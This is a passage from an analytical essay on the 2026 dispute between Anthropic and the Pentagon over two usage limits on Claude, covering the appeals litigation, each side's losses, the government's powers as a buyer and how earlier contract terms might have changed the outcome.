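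The second ruling leaves the military exclusion in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Such petitions usually have little chance of success, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, thinks this one has a better chance because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, and cites three cases since 2018 in which it reversed decisions favouring the executive. The court does not seem to have ruled on the petition by early December.

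### What each side lost

The Pentagon had to replace a model that its secretary had praised. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon kept using Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. Other parts of the government still wanted the company's products. In April, news reports cited by Lin described the National Security Agency and NASA starting to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model for finding security flaws.

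The agreement itself was small relative to Anthropic's other revenue, but the wider ban threatened the company far more. Anthropic told the California court that the full measures would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its income from defence contractors and related customers, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. One partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

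These are Anthropic's own estimates, made while it was seeking relief from the court. Lin suspended the measures before her in March, so the company never felt their full effect outside defence. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing in November, so the dispute evidently did not deter investors.

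OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Lin's order mentions the deal only in passing, through press coverage of an internal memo in which Amodei dismissed OpenAI's reported "safety layer" as "safety theater". Amodei was criticising a rival that had just won business from his own customer, so his description is weak evidence of what OpenAI agreed to. Hegseth's January rule suggests that any replacement supplier had to accept "any lawful use", though a contract with those words could still include technical safeguards. Other developers also began promoting their models for defence and classified work, according to Mondaq.

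Replacing the software took longer than finding another supplier. The 180 days ran until the start of September, and military contractors had to trace where Claude was built into their products. The exclusion covers work under a Pentagon contract, but lawyers still disagree about whether that includes, for example, an accounting tool that runs on Claude.

### Powers an ordinary buyer lacks

A benefits agency whose supplier refused a new term could improve its offer, accept the refusal or buy from someone else. The Pentagon could also have bought elsewhere, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. Instead, the government told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic, told the company's other customers to choose between Anthropic and the military, and gave the company a label normally reserved for firms linked to foreign adversaries. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences"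 if Anthropic did not cooperate during the phase-out.

These powers meant that refusing could cost Anthropic far more. Under the agreement alone, it stood to lose at most about $100 million a year. If the wider ban had cost it even $2 billion in 2026, refusing would have been 20 times as expensive. The company still refused, perhaps because it cared that much about the two limits, feared that other customers would demand the same concession, or expected to win in court.

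Threats on this scale can also make later purchases harder. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without warning. Some bidders may raise their prices to cover that risk, as investors did in Latin American concessions. Others may decide it is dangerous to state limits openly, and so not disclose what their models can't safely do. That would hurt the buyer, who can plan around a restriction in a contract much more easily than around a weakness it doesn't know about.

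### Would earlier terms have helped?

If the Pentagon had made "all lawful uses" a mandatory requirement before the July 2025 award, Anthropic would probably have declined. This can only be inferred, but Anthropic described the two limits as essential to its founding purpose and later kept them under much heavier pressure. The disagreement would then have come months earlier, before the new agreement deepened the Pentagon's reliance on Claude, and it might have remained a quiet decision not to bid.

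Setting its terms before award would have left the Pentagon with fewer suppliers to choose from. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers available, but Anthropic had been first onto the classified networks, and a rival might have needed months to follow. The Pentagon might reasonably have decided that two narrow limits were worth accepting, and its conduct until autumn 2025 suggests that it did.

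More basically, the Pentagon may not have known in July 2025 that it wanted this term. Hegseth's general rule came six months later. The usage policy already contained the two bans, so the dispute arose more from the Pentagon changing its mind about existing terms than from a failure to settle them. Settling requirements early can't protect a buyer against later changes in its own policy. Since January 2026 the Pentagon has at least announced its position in advance, so developers that want similar limits can choose not to bid, which will leave it with fewer bids to compare.

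The original contracts could have set out what would happen if either side changed its mind. They could have required the Pentagon to give notice before seeking a new use, and Anthropic to keep supplying Claude on the old terms for six months if the two couldn't agree. Amodei offered to help with a handover anyway, so this would probably have been a small burden. The contracts could also have made autonomous use conditional on passing a test that both sides accepted, which would have let them measure the reliability that Anthropic doubted. A test would have helped less with mass surveillance, where the two sides disagreed about whether existing law protected Americans enough.
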